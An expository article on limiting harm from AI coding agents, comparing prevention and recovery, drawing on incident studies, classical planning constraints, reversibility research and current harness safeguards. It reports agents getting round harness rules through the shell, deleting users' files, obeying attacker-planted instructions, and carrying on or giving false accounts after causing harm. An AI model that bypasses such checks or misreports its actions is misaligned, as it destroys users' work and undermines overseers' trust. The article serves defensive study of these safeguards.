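# Undoing an AI agent's actions versus preventing harm before it acts

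## Two ways to limit the damage an agent can do

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Today a language model usually chooses the actions, and the most common kind of agent writes software. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task looks finished. Along the way it may overwrite the wrong file or send an unintended message. People who use agents limit such damage by stopping a harmful action before it happens or by restoring the earlier state afterwards.

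A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into actions. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as editing a file, running a command or calling a web service. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

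Most safeguards sit in the harness, since it carries out the calls and can ask the user first. But how much information it has about a call depends on the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness's built-in tools, which read, write and search files, from the shell tool, which passes text to the operating system to run as a command. The harness can identify which file a built-in tool will touch, but for the shell tool it has only the text of the command, which can start any program the user could, with the user's own privileges.

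An action's effect matters most, meaning the change it makes in the world, including what someone has learned from it. Undoing a command can easily leave its effect in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data the call has already copied.

Prevention means stopping or altering a harmful action before it takes effect. The harness may refuse the call or ask the user, or a constraint inside the agent's planner may keep the harmful step out of the plan. Recovery means returning to an earlier acceptable state after the action has taken effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mechanism for each. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes permissions, which set what the agent may do without asking, and checkpoints, which are copies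 of files that the harness saves before the agent edits them. Checkpoints cover only changes to files, and the guide refers the user to permissions for actions on databases, outside services and deployments.

### What recovery needs

Recovery requires that somebody notices the harm, somebody saved a copy of an earlier state, that copy survived the harm, and nobody outside the system has yet acted on the effect.

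Zhong and colleagues gathered the broadest evidence on how often these conditions fail. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026, and analysed the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the cases whose outcome they could establish, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People seldom report mistakes they can quickly reverse, so these figures probably overstate how often recovery fails in ordinary use, but they show that it often fails when the harm is serious enough to report.

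Users usually notice the harm an agent causes them. In the reports that gave this information, 83% of users saw the harm immediately, 10% saw it later, and 8% never knew. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved the silent theft of credentials. The agent's own account is not a reliable way to detect harm. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%.

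Delaying an undo can make it fail or cause new damage. Anthropic states that Claude Code, by default, deletes a session's file copies about 30 days after it last saved one. Other people may also edit the same file before the undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this case in *Can You Undo It?* by letting an agent and then somebody else edit a file, then restoring the whole file to its state before the agent's edit. In all eight such trials, the restoration returned the file exactly to its starting state and erased the other person's work.

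An earlier state exists only if someone or something saved it. Developers mostly rely on git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files, called commits, in a repository. According to *Undoing Things*, a chapter of git's handbook, users can almost always recover anything they have committed, but work they never committed is "likely never to be seen again". The losses that Zhong and colleagues found fit this pattern. Of the cases with a known outcome, 23% were total losses, which included personal data with no backup, and another 17% were partial losses, which included work that the user had not yet committed.

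The copy must also be complete, and the person restoring it must have permission to write it back. Waghmare and Sufi require both for exact restoration. An audit log may perfectly record the old value of an access setting, but a developer who lacks permission to change the setting can't use the log to restore it.

Even a complete copy offers no protection if the agent can delete it along with the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported that a developer had told an agent to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The test area held 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the test area, the deletion followed those pointers and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the contents of the git repository. Git could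 still list thousands of file names, but the stored versions of those files were gone. The account rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online, so the details are hard to confirm. Even so, git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, as Zhong and colleagues note, and an agent that can delete the project's files can delete that folder too. A copy on another machine, where the agent had no permission to delete files, would have survived.

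Restoration also comes too late once someone outside has acted on the effect. Whether merely seeing the effect also makes it too late depends on the harm. If a website shows the wrong price for an hour and nobody buys, putting the old price back repairs nearly everything, even though some visitors saw the error. If the website shows a password, the harm is done when someone reads it, because a leaked credential, in the words of Zhong and colleagues, "cannot be unread". Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter rule for all effects, allowing exact restoration only where no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

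### What prevention needs

Prevention works only if someone foresees the harm, at the latest when the request for the action appears on the screen, and the agent cannot bypass the check.

Harm is hard to foresee because the text of a command may not show its effect. In one report that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because on many systems the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the home directory. A person asked to approve that command would have needed to spot the missing escape character. The routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` is even harder to judge, because approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Someone writing a rule in advance has to anticipate even more, because they can't see the particular command.

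Computer security has long required that every access go through the check and that the program under control be unable to alter it. Coding agents often fall short of this without any ill intent. Zhong and colleagues found a gap between the built-in tools and the shell in 77 of the 290 reports. For instance, when the harness refused to let the agent read a file with the built-in tool, the agent could print the same file with a shell command. Filtering the text of shell commands narrows the gap but leaves much of it open. A rule against the standard deletion command `rm` doesn't block `unlink`, the delete option of the `find` command, or a line of Python that removes the file. Coverage can also be partial by design. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from other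 suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Recovery's great advantage is that it requires much less foresight than prevention. An intact copy of the project protects against both the misread tilde and the hostile script, even though nobody predicted either. Recovery also lets the agent work without stopping to ask. Prevention, by contrast, doesn't require an earlier copy or depend on someone noticing the harm quickly. It still works when an outsider would otherwise see or act on the result at once, as when a check keeps a secret from leaving the machine.

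### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

How much recovery can do depends on the effect. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines reversible, compensable and irreversible effects. A reversible effect is one that a known action or a stored copy can fully remove, as when someone creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable effect has no exact inverse, but a later action can offset it at some cost, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible effect is one that no available action can remove or adequately offset, such as the deletion of data that nobody had backed up and that existed nowhere else.

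Zhai and colleagues also separate the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's state is its conversation and the information it has gathered. A user can always cut that back to an earlier point, but can restore the world only as far as the effects of the agent's actions allow. Claude Code's menu reflects this split by offering to rewind the conversation while keeping the current code. If a user picks that option after a mistake, the mistake stays in the project but the agent no longer has a record of it in its conversation. Zhai and colleagues further conclude that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no better model or planner can avoid the burden of offsetting it. Only different tools, or an order of work that puts such actions last, would reduce that burden.

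The same action can be reversible at one moment and irreversible the next. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a tick in a checkbox as reversible until someone submits the form, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Reversibility can also depend on the set-up in which the action is taken, as it does for closing a browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain web form, closed the tab and reopened it. The unsaved text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Their set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the results can't be used to rank the browsers.

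The definitions are hardest to apply to email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The two classifications conflict less when applied to effects instead of actions, because a single email has several effects. A customer who read the wrong date and changed her plans can change them back, perhaps with an apology and a voucher, but nothing can undo her having read the message. Waghmare and Sufi class the whole action by its worst effect, which is safer when deciding whether to let an agent proceed alone.

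Actions also tend to look less reversible on closer review. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. One of them then reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, and placed only two tools in that class. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. The review was not an independent test, because the reviewer approved most ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals. Still, much of the disagreement came from questions that any user of an agent faces, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who can repair it.

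### A booking system as a running example

The following case is invented. A company takes reservations through an online booking system, and a developer asks a coding agent to correct the way the system handles cancellations. In one session the agent does six things, and all of them turn out to be mistakes:

1. It edits source files that git tracks.
2. It deletes a configuration file through the shell. Git has instructions to ignore this file.
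3. It changes records in the production database, the live one that customers' bookings depend on.
4. It issues a refund through a payment service.
5. It emails 40 customers.
6. It pushes (uploads) a file to a public repository. The file contains an access key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it use one of the company's services.

File recovery will restore the source files if the developer had committed the good versions and the repository is intact. Git's history normally holds no copy of the configuration file, because ignored files are "intentionally untracked", and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints do not track changes made by shell commands. Recovering that file therefore usually depends on having a copy somewhere else. The database records, the refund, the emails and the exposed key all need other remedies.

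## Writing harm avoidance into the plan

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical case similar to the deleted configuration file in the booking system. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of papers, without first backing them up to tape. Weld and Etzioni wanted the agent's planner to rule out such a solution before the agent ran any commands. They named the paper after the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot may not injure a human being.

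The university already had an agent that could do this kind of damage. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a "softbot" (software robot) that worked through a Unix shell and the early web and could transfer files, send email and change files on disk. A user stated a goal, and the softbot's planner worked out which commands would reach it. Etzioni and Weld thought the planner was the greatest danger. Many plans can reach the same goal with different side effects, so a planner that guarantees success may still choose a harmful plan.

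### How a classical planner works

The proposal extends classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes a planning algorithm as taking three inputs: a description of the world at the start, a goal, and the actions the agent can take.

The simplest common notation is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define a state s as the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set of facts it makes false, del(a). The agent can take the action only if every precondition is true in s. The new state is then

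a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Action a removes the facts in del(a) from the state, then adds the facts in add(a). For example, uncompressing a letter might have the precondition that the letter is compressed, delete that fact and add the fact that the letter is readable. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can take in order and that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

Unlike STRIPS, the language Weld and Etzioni used lets an action's effects depend on conditions. For example, renaming a file destroys another file only if one with the new name already exists.

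Weld and Etzioni had in mind a planner that works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, adds it to the draft plan, turns that action's preconditions into subgoals and looks for actions that achieve those. If it runs out of options, it goes back and tries a different action. Their safety check happens when the planner is about to add an action, before a harmful step can be carried out.

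Weld and Etzioni considered more expressive ways to describe harm before settling for two simple constraints that an ordinary planner can check. An agent could score every possible state of the world, but it would then be looking for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. It could also prove that each action is harmless before taking it, but such proofs take too much computation in a general logic of time. A programmer could build safe reactions into the agent by hand, but would have to repeat the work for every kind of goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

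### Two constraints with different force

They called the stronger constraint `dont-disturb`. To protect files that have no backup, a user could write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for anything the rule might apply to. If an item has a copy on tape or still exists as a file, the agent must keep at least one of those conditions true.

For the general definition, let W₀ describe the world at the start, and let Wⱼ describe it after the agent's jth action. Let C be the condition to protect, and let θ be a substitution that replaces the variables in C with particular objects, such as f with `paper.tex`. The notation W ⊨ C means that C follows from W. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

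if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Whatever instance of C held at the start must hold after every action.

The agent has to avoid new violations but need not repair old ones. Weld and Etzioni gave the example of a rule that all files belonging to a user called Gore must be protected from reading. If one of them is already readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it readable. Because old violations need no repair, an agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other. However, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of constraints is consistent when they require a condition to be true over a period.

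Sometimes `dont-disturb` is too strong. If a rule told the agent never to disturb compressed files, it could not uncompress a letter even for the minute it takes to print it. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined `restore`, which applies only to the final state, Wₙ. With G as the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbol ¬ means "not". Any instance of C that held at the start must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. Under restore(compressed(f)), the agent may uncompress any number of files if it compresses them again before it finishes. But if the user asked for an uncompressed letter, the letter stays uncompressed.

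The constraints also differ in rank. `dont-disturb` overrides the goal, and the goal overrides `restore`. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting LaTeX files that have no backup, it must refuse the request. If it can carry out a request only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should go ahead. `restore` therefore forbids nothing and amounts to cleanup planned in advance.

The formula for `restore` is slightly stricter than this ranking because it permits a mess only when the goal logically requires one. If the goal doesn't logically require a mess but the agent can't achieve the goal without making one, the plan violates the formula, though Weld and Etzioni would still have the agent proceed.

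Because `restore` applies only at the end of the plan, it is the wrong constraint for any harm that takes effect at once. Suppose a user wrote `restore(private(f))` to protect confidential files. The agent could make a file public, finish its task and make the file private again. The plan would satisfy the constraint even if a stranger had downloaded the file in the meantime. Protecting confidentiality requires `dont-disturb`, which applies after every action.

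### The violation test and four repairs

Before the planner adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. Weld and Etzioni called this comparison violation(E, C), where E is the effect and C is the condition to protect. The result is "false" if the two cannot conflict and "true" if the effect is certain to break the condition. Otherwise, it is an expression for when they conflict. For example, if an effect makes P false and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because losing P breaks the condition only if Q is also false.

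Unless the result is "false", the planner must use one of four repairs:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm, and the planner may add it.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner may add the action and make it a subgoal that the condition is false when the action runs.
3. Evade: the planner may add the action if it can arrange for the conflict not to exist once the action has run. It works out what must be true beforehand and makes that a subgoal.
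4. Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the agent that needs disk space is considering `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning that the file no longer exists. The tape rule protects the condition "on tape or still a file", so the violation test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that the deletion breaks the rule if the file has no copy on tape.

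The planner can't disavow the effect, because `paper.tex` existed at the start, and it can't confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the conflict only if `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` is true after the deletion. Since `rm` doesn't change what is on the tape, the copy must already be there when the command runs. The planner therefore makes the tape copy a subgoal and adds a step to archive the file before the deletion. If it can't write to tape, it must refuse the deletion and look for something else to remove.

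Evasion shows that prevention and recovery can work together. The constraint prevents deletion without a backup, so the agent has to create the copy that a later recovery will need. In the booking system, a similar rule would have made the agent copy the ignored configuration file before deleting it.

The same form of rule also works where a copy can't help. A rule such as dont-disturb(approved(m) ∨ ¬sent(m)) allows the agent to send message m only after someone has approved it. To evade a violation, the planner would have to get approval first, much as current coding tools ask before they run certain commands. This gives someone a chance to catch a mistake before the message is sent, but no way to undo it afterwards.

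A single violation test is fast. It takes O(ec) time, which grows at most in proportion to e times c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard logical form. For `rm paper.tex` and the tape rule, e is 1 and c is 2. The repairs are also fast, since refusing takes constant time and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description.

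The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Each refusal removes a branch the planner would otherwise explore, which may speed up the search. But if the planner has refused all the short plans, it may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never stop. Even without safety constraints, deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

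### Cleaning up in two phases

For `restore`, Weld and Etzioni proposed that the agent plan in two phases. The planner first looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then uses the violation test to find actions in that plan that break a `restore` constraint, and adds a cleanup goal for each instance that was true at the start.

Suppose the user wants to print a compressed letter under the constraint restore(compressed(f)). In the first phase, the planner produces the plan "uncompress the letter, print it". In the second phase, the violation test detects that uncompressing the letter makes compressed(letter) false. Because compressed(letter) was true at the start, the planner makes it a new goal and adds a final step that compresses the letter again. This step must come after printing because the printer can't read a compressed letter. A planner that handles the printing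 goal first and the cleanup goal last will find this order.

Cleanup can make a new mess; for example, wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. So the planner also tests every action it adds in the second phase, and plans either to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

The method can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose an agent can print a large photograph by shrinking either the original file or a temporary copy, and the user wants originals restored to full size. Since the first phase ignores tidiness, it may choose to shrink the original, and no action in the second phase can bring back the lost detail. Weld and Etzioni could have let the planner return to the first phase whenever cleanup failed, but the planner might then have to search every possible way of reaching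 the goal.

They reported that this problem had not come up in the cases they investigated, which included searching old mail files and compressing them again. One reason they gave was that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, often by design. The other was that cleanup goals seldom interfere with one another, so a planner can usually achieve them in any order. When both conditions hold, the extra planning work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

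The evidence is thin because the paper offers only worked examples and arguments about computing time, with no experiments. In their article on the softbot, Etzioni and Weld described the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

### Where the assumptions break

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the planner can guarantee safety only under the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent must know the starting state completely and correctly, and it must be the only cause of change. Its actions must have fully predictable effects, and each action's description must list every fact the action changes.

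Agents that work on real computers regularly fail to meet the last of these conditions. In the incident with the Windows junctions, an agent emptied a test folder and destroyed live files elsewhere on the disk. A description of "delete this folder" that listed only the files inside the folder would have passed the violation test. Many shell commands, such as `python3 setup.py`, have no description, so the planner would have nothing to compare with the constraint.

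The tape rule can also fail if an action's description omits an effect. Suppose the agent archives `paper.tex` to tape, the author adds a chapter, and the agent later deletes the file. If the description of "edit a file" omits that editing makes the tape copy out of date, `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` remains true in the planner's model, so the rule allows the deletion and the new chapter is lost.

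An action's effects are not always predictable either. A tape drive may fail halfway through a backup, and an agent that follows its plan without checking the result would then delete the only good copy.

Other people also change the same files, so an agent under restore(compressed(f)) might compress a file that a colleague had deliberately opened in the meantime. Weld and Etzioni discussed a similar conflict in an agent that cleans up after people as well as itself. It doesn't know what those people are trying to do or when they have finished, so it might tidy up while they are still working.

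Even under perfect assumptions, `restore` is limited because, as Weld and Etzioni wrote, "Some changes cannot be restored". Some tasks also use up resources for good reasons. Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, `min-consume`, that would require an agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least might again require examining every plan that reaches the goal. The researchers left this problem open, along with how to relax the assumptions that the agent has complete knowledge and that only the agent changes the world.

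### When an action counts as reversible

Weld and Etzioni relied on most actions being reversible, but they did not define "reversible". Later researchers did, and their definitions show how much an agent has to know before it can undo an action by taking further actions.

In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber dropped the assumption that actions always have the expected effect. They gave the example of a shopper who picks up the wrong, more expensive milk and may not notice until she lacks the money to pay for it. An agent that compares the actual state with the expected one as it acts can find the mistake earlier. It can then work out where the plan went wrong, return to that point and continue.

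To return to an earlier state, the agent needs reverse actions. Action A′ is a reverse action for A if, whenever A leads from state S to state S′, taking A′ in S′ always leads back to S. Eiter and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that throws blocks inaccurately but can also carry them precisely. Carrying a thrown block back to its original position undoes the throw, wherever the block landed. One reverse action can also undo several steps. After four moves of the same block, a single carry returns it to where it began.

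Some reversals work only under a condition. If the agent must name the block's current position to carry it, a reversal written in advance works only when the block has landed in the named position. Eiter and colleagues therefore allowed conditional reversals. They also proposed that the agent compute a library of reversals before it starts work, since looking one up is faster than planning one during a failure. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) later distinguished sequences that an agent can undo from those that are "committed choices".

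Whether a reverse action exists depends on which other actions are available. In one small example from the earlier paper, an agent can put a puppy into water and can dry it with a towel. The description includes no action for taking the puppy out, so putting it into the water is irreversible in that model, even though any bystander could take it out.

In 2020 Morak, Chrpa, Faber and Fišer published a general framework in which reversibility depends on the set of states under consideration. As Faber and colleagues summarise it, an action a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of actions π undoes it from anywhere in that set. For every s in S in which the agent can take a, the agent must be able to carry out π afterwards, and

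π[a[s]] = s

A small example from Faber and colleagues shows how demanding this is. It has one fact, f, and two actions. Suppose f means that a server's alerts are on. The agent can turn alerts off only when they are on, so turning them back on always restores the earlier state. But it can turn alerts on whether or not they are already on. To undo that action, it should turn them off if they were off before and do nothing if they were already on. Both cases end in the same state, so the agent can't tell from the result which undo is right, and no fixed sequence of actions works for both.

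More generally, an action can have a fixed reverse plan that works across all possible states only if its precondition mentions every fact the action changes, because otherwise the agent doesn't know the old values. If an action overwrites a setting without checking it, the agent can't know which value to restore unless someone recorded it first.

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, uses a looser definition, in which an action is undoable if there is a route back from every state the agent can reach, even if the route differs from state to state. In one standard planning problem, flying an aircraft burns fuel, so the agent can undo a flight by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again, but not by flying back alone. In another, an agent that has switched off a satellite's instrument must switch it on again, turn the satellite towards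 a calibration target and recalibrate the instrument to undo the action. The undo plan contained 20 actions and six observations.

They also tested actions from 35 standard planning domains, this time asking only whether the agent could always get back to a state at least as good as the original. In nine domains, every action had a suitable one-step inverse. In 17 domains, they proved that many actions had no guaranteed way back. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the tests included some states that an agent could never reach. In one domain, every action could be undone from the states the agent could reach. The domains are mostly puzzles and logistics problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often software actions are reversible. But they show that an agent can't assume its actions are reversible just because a few familiar ones are.

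Planners can also use this information to prevent harm. Daum and colleagues cite a 1997 spacecraft controller that could take irreversible actions only when repairing a failure.

### Planning an undo for cloud resources

In cloud computing, a customer rents virtual machines and disks from a provider and controls them by sending commands. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, pointed out that an administrator can delete a production disk with a few wrong commands. They wanted to give administrators a way to return their systems to an earlier acceptable state.

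Running the opposite commands in reverse order doesn't always undo a change. An administrator can attach a disk to a running machine without trouble, but Weber and colleagues noted that detaching it while the machine is running may cause problems. Changing the rules that automatically add or remove machines also changes how many are running, so restoring the old rules may not be enough. Weber and colleagues therefore treated undo as a planning problem, in which a planner searches for commands that lead from the present state back to the earlier one. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) bases this method on an abstract model of each command's effects.

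Daum and colleagues report that the model covered 35 commands for Amazon's cloud service. To find out which of them an administrator could undo, the checker created one representative object of each type, such as a machine or a disk, and used a planner to look for a way to reverse each command. The check took three seconds and classified every command as undoable except the one that creates an automatically scaled group of machines.

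There are two reasons to be less confident in this result. The checker left out some states to save time, so it could wrongly classify a command as reversible. People also had to add conditions missing from the command descriptions, such as that a stopped machine has no network address attached. Without that condition, the checker wrongly reported that administrators could not undo starting a machine. Daum and colleagues had a planner find these conditions automatically and covered the missing states, which took slightly more computing time.

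Undoing a command can also cause damage that the command did not. A customer can resize a virtual machine only while it is stopped. To restore the old size, the undo plan has to stop the machine, resize it and start it again, and the restart may overwrite properties that no command can restore.

The largest risk comes from effects the model leaves out. The model covered a resource's status, its attributes and its connections to other resources. Deleting a virtual disk also destroys the data on it, as the 2013 paper acknowledges. A planner that checked only the modelled facts could create an empty disk of the same size, attach it to the same machine and report that it had restored the earlier state. The system from Weber's group would replace a command that has no inverse with a harmless stand-in, and carry out the real command only when the administrator confirmed the changes. Like the tape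 rule, this keeps recovery possible by temporarily preventing the harmful step.

Later work still depends on a model. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a follow-up that aimed to handle larger systems, notes that cloud customers have only "limited visibility and indirect control". For language-model agents, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts to write down by hand which tool calls reverse which others, and warns that an undo sequence derived from these entries does not prove that recovery will succeed.

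A planner that has to restore an earlier state therefore needs a correct description of what each action changed and actions that can reverse those changes. Restoring from a stored copy requires neither, so the developer can put back the booking system's configuration file without knowing which command deleted it, whether that command has an inverse or what else the agent was trying to do.

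## Stopping commands before they run in current coding tools

Current coding tools have no description of what each shell command changes, so they can't test a command against a constraint as Weld and Etzioni's planner would. Instead, they use several simpler checks that can stop an action before it takes effect. The harness applies rules to its own file tools and compares the text of shell commands with patterns. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a running command can reach. The harness leaves many of the remaining decisions to the user through an approval prompt or, since spring 2026, to a second language model that reviews the action.

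### Rules, filters and sandboxes

The harness runs its built-in file tools itself, so it has the exact path before each access and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses respond by default when an agent uses a built-in tool to write outside the project folder. Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot blocked the write, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, and Cursor allowed it. None of these rules covers shell commands.

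Most harnesses have a filter that allows a shell command, refuses it or asks the user, depending on the command's text. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code and 120 in Codex, whose rules take up 4,700 lines of code. Filters work best for commands with a narrow, fixed effect, such as `ls`, which shows the contents of a folder. Anthropic lists it among the read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking.

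The command `python3 setup.py` is much harder to filter because its text names only a program and a script. The command's effect depends on what the script contains, what other code it loads and how the machine is set up. The same command may install a package one day and delete a folder the next, after somebody edits the script. A rule that allows or blocks the command does so in both cases. Blocking one command also doesn't rule out the result, because different commands can have the same effect.

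A check on effects takes place later, when the running program asks the operating system to open, change or delete a particular file. By then the path and the operation are definite, and the check doesn't depend on which command led to them. A rule protecting the folder that holds the user's access keys applies to `setup.py` as it does to any other program. But the operating system has no information about what the user wanted, so a program that may write to a folder can delete either an old log or the only copy of a configuration file.

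Sandboxes are the most common check of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands without network access and lets them write only to the current project and temporary folders. The project's git history folder is read-only, so a command that wipes the project's files leaves the committed versions intact.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A sandbox mainly limits the damage, but an agent in the default Codex sandbox could still delete the booking system's ignored configuration file, because the file is inside the project.

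Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offers to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to change the home directory setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or an automatic reviewer.

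### Approval prompts

A user who reads an approval prompt knows what the task is for, and a filter or sandbox can't take that into account. However, the prompt shows the command, not its effect. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt in which the user had to read a script of several chained commands to approve replacing one word in one file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless.

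Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that fits what security researchers call approval fatigue. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers working on their own projects may refuse more often.

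Many users also remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with `python` or `node`, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### What went wrong in 290 public reports

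The study by Zhong and colleagues shows how these gates failed in practice, mostly before automatic reviewers existed. Its reports end in March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, with 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor. The researchers found 205 reports on GitHub, 31 on social media, 25 on product forums, 18 on blogs and 11 in the National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

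They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to files, such as an agent replacing source code with placeholder text. Another 39% involved deletions, and 17% involved leaked secrets. A complete copy of the files could have reversed the writes and deletions, but not the leaks. It would often have needed to cover more than the project, because 42% of cases did harm outside it: 15% affected system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets. Among the 207 cases, 40% of known outcomes were wholly or partly unrecoverable.

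The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports. Many reports had several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Guardrails in the harness failed | 147 |
| – Rules for built-in tools did not cover the shell | 77 |
| – A filter matched the command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| – A sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm | 41 |
| Fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 |
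| The user had let actions run without approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not show the effect | 31 |
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The model followed instructions that an attacker had planted | 21 |

Strict rules can lead to harm indirectly when users switch them off to get work done. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

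Written instructions don't reliably stop commands either. In 28 reports, the harness had removed the user's instruction when shortening the conversation to save space, and even a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose an instruction such as "don't push" in the same way, and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. The harness stores deny rules outside the conversation and applies them in every permission mode.

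These figures can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions, harmful and harmless, the 290 reports were drawn from. People are also more likely to publicly report harm that is hard to reverse, and they usually have nothing to report when a gate works. So guardrail failures in 147 of the 290 reports don't mean that guardrails fail half the time.

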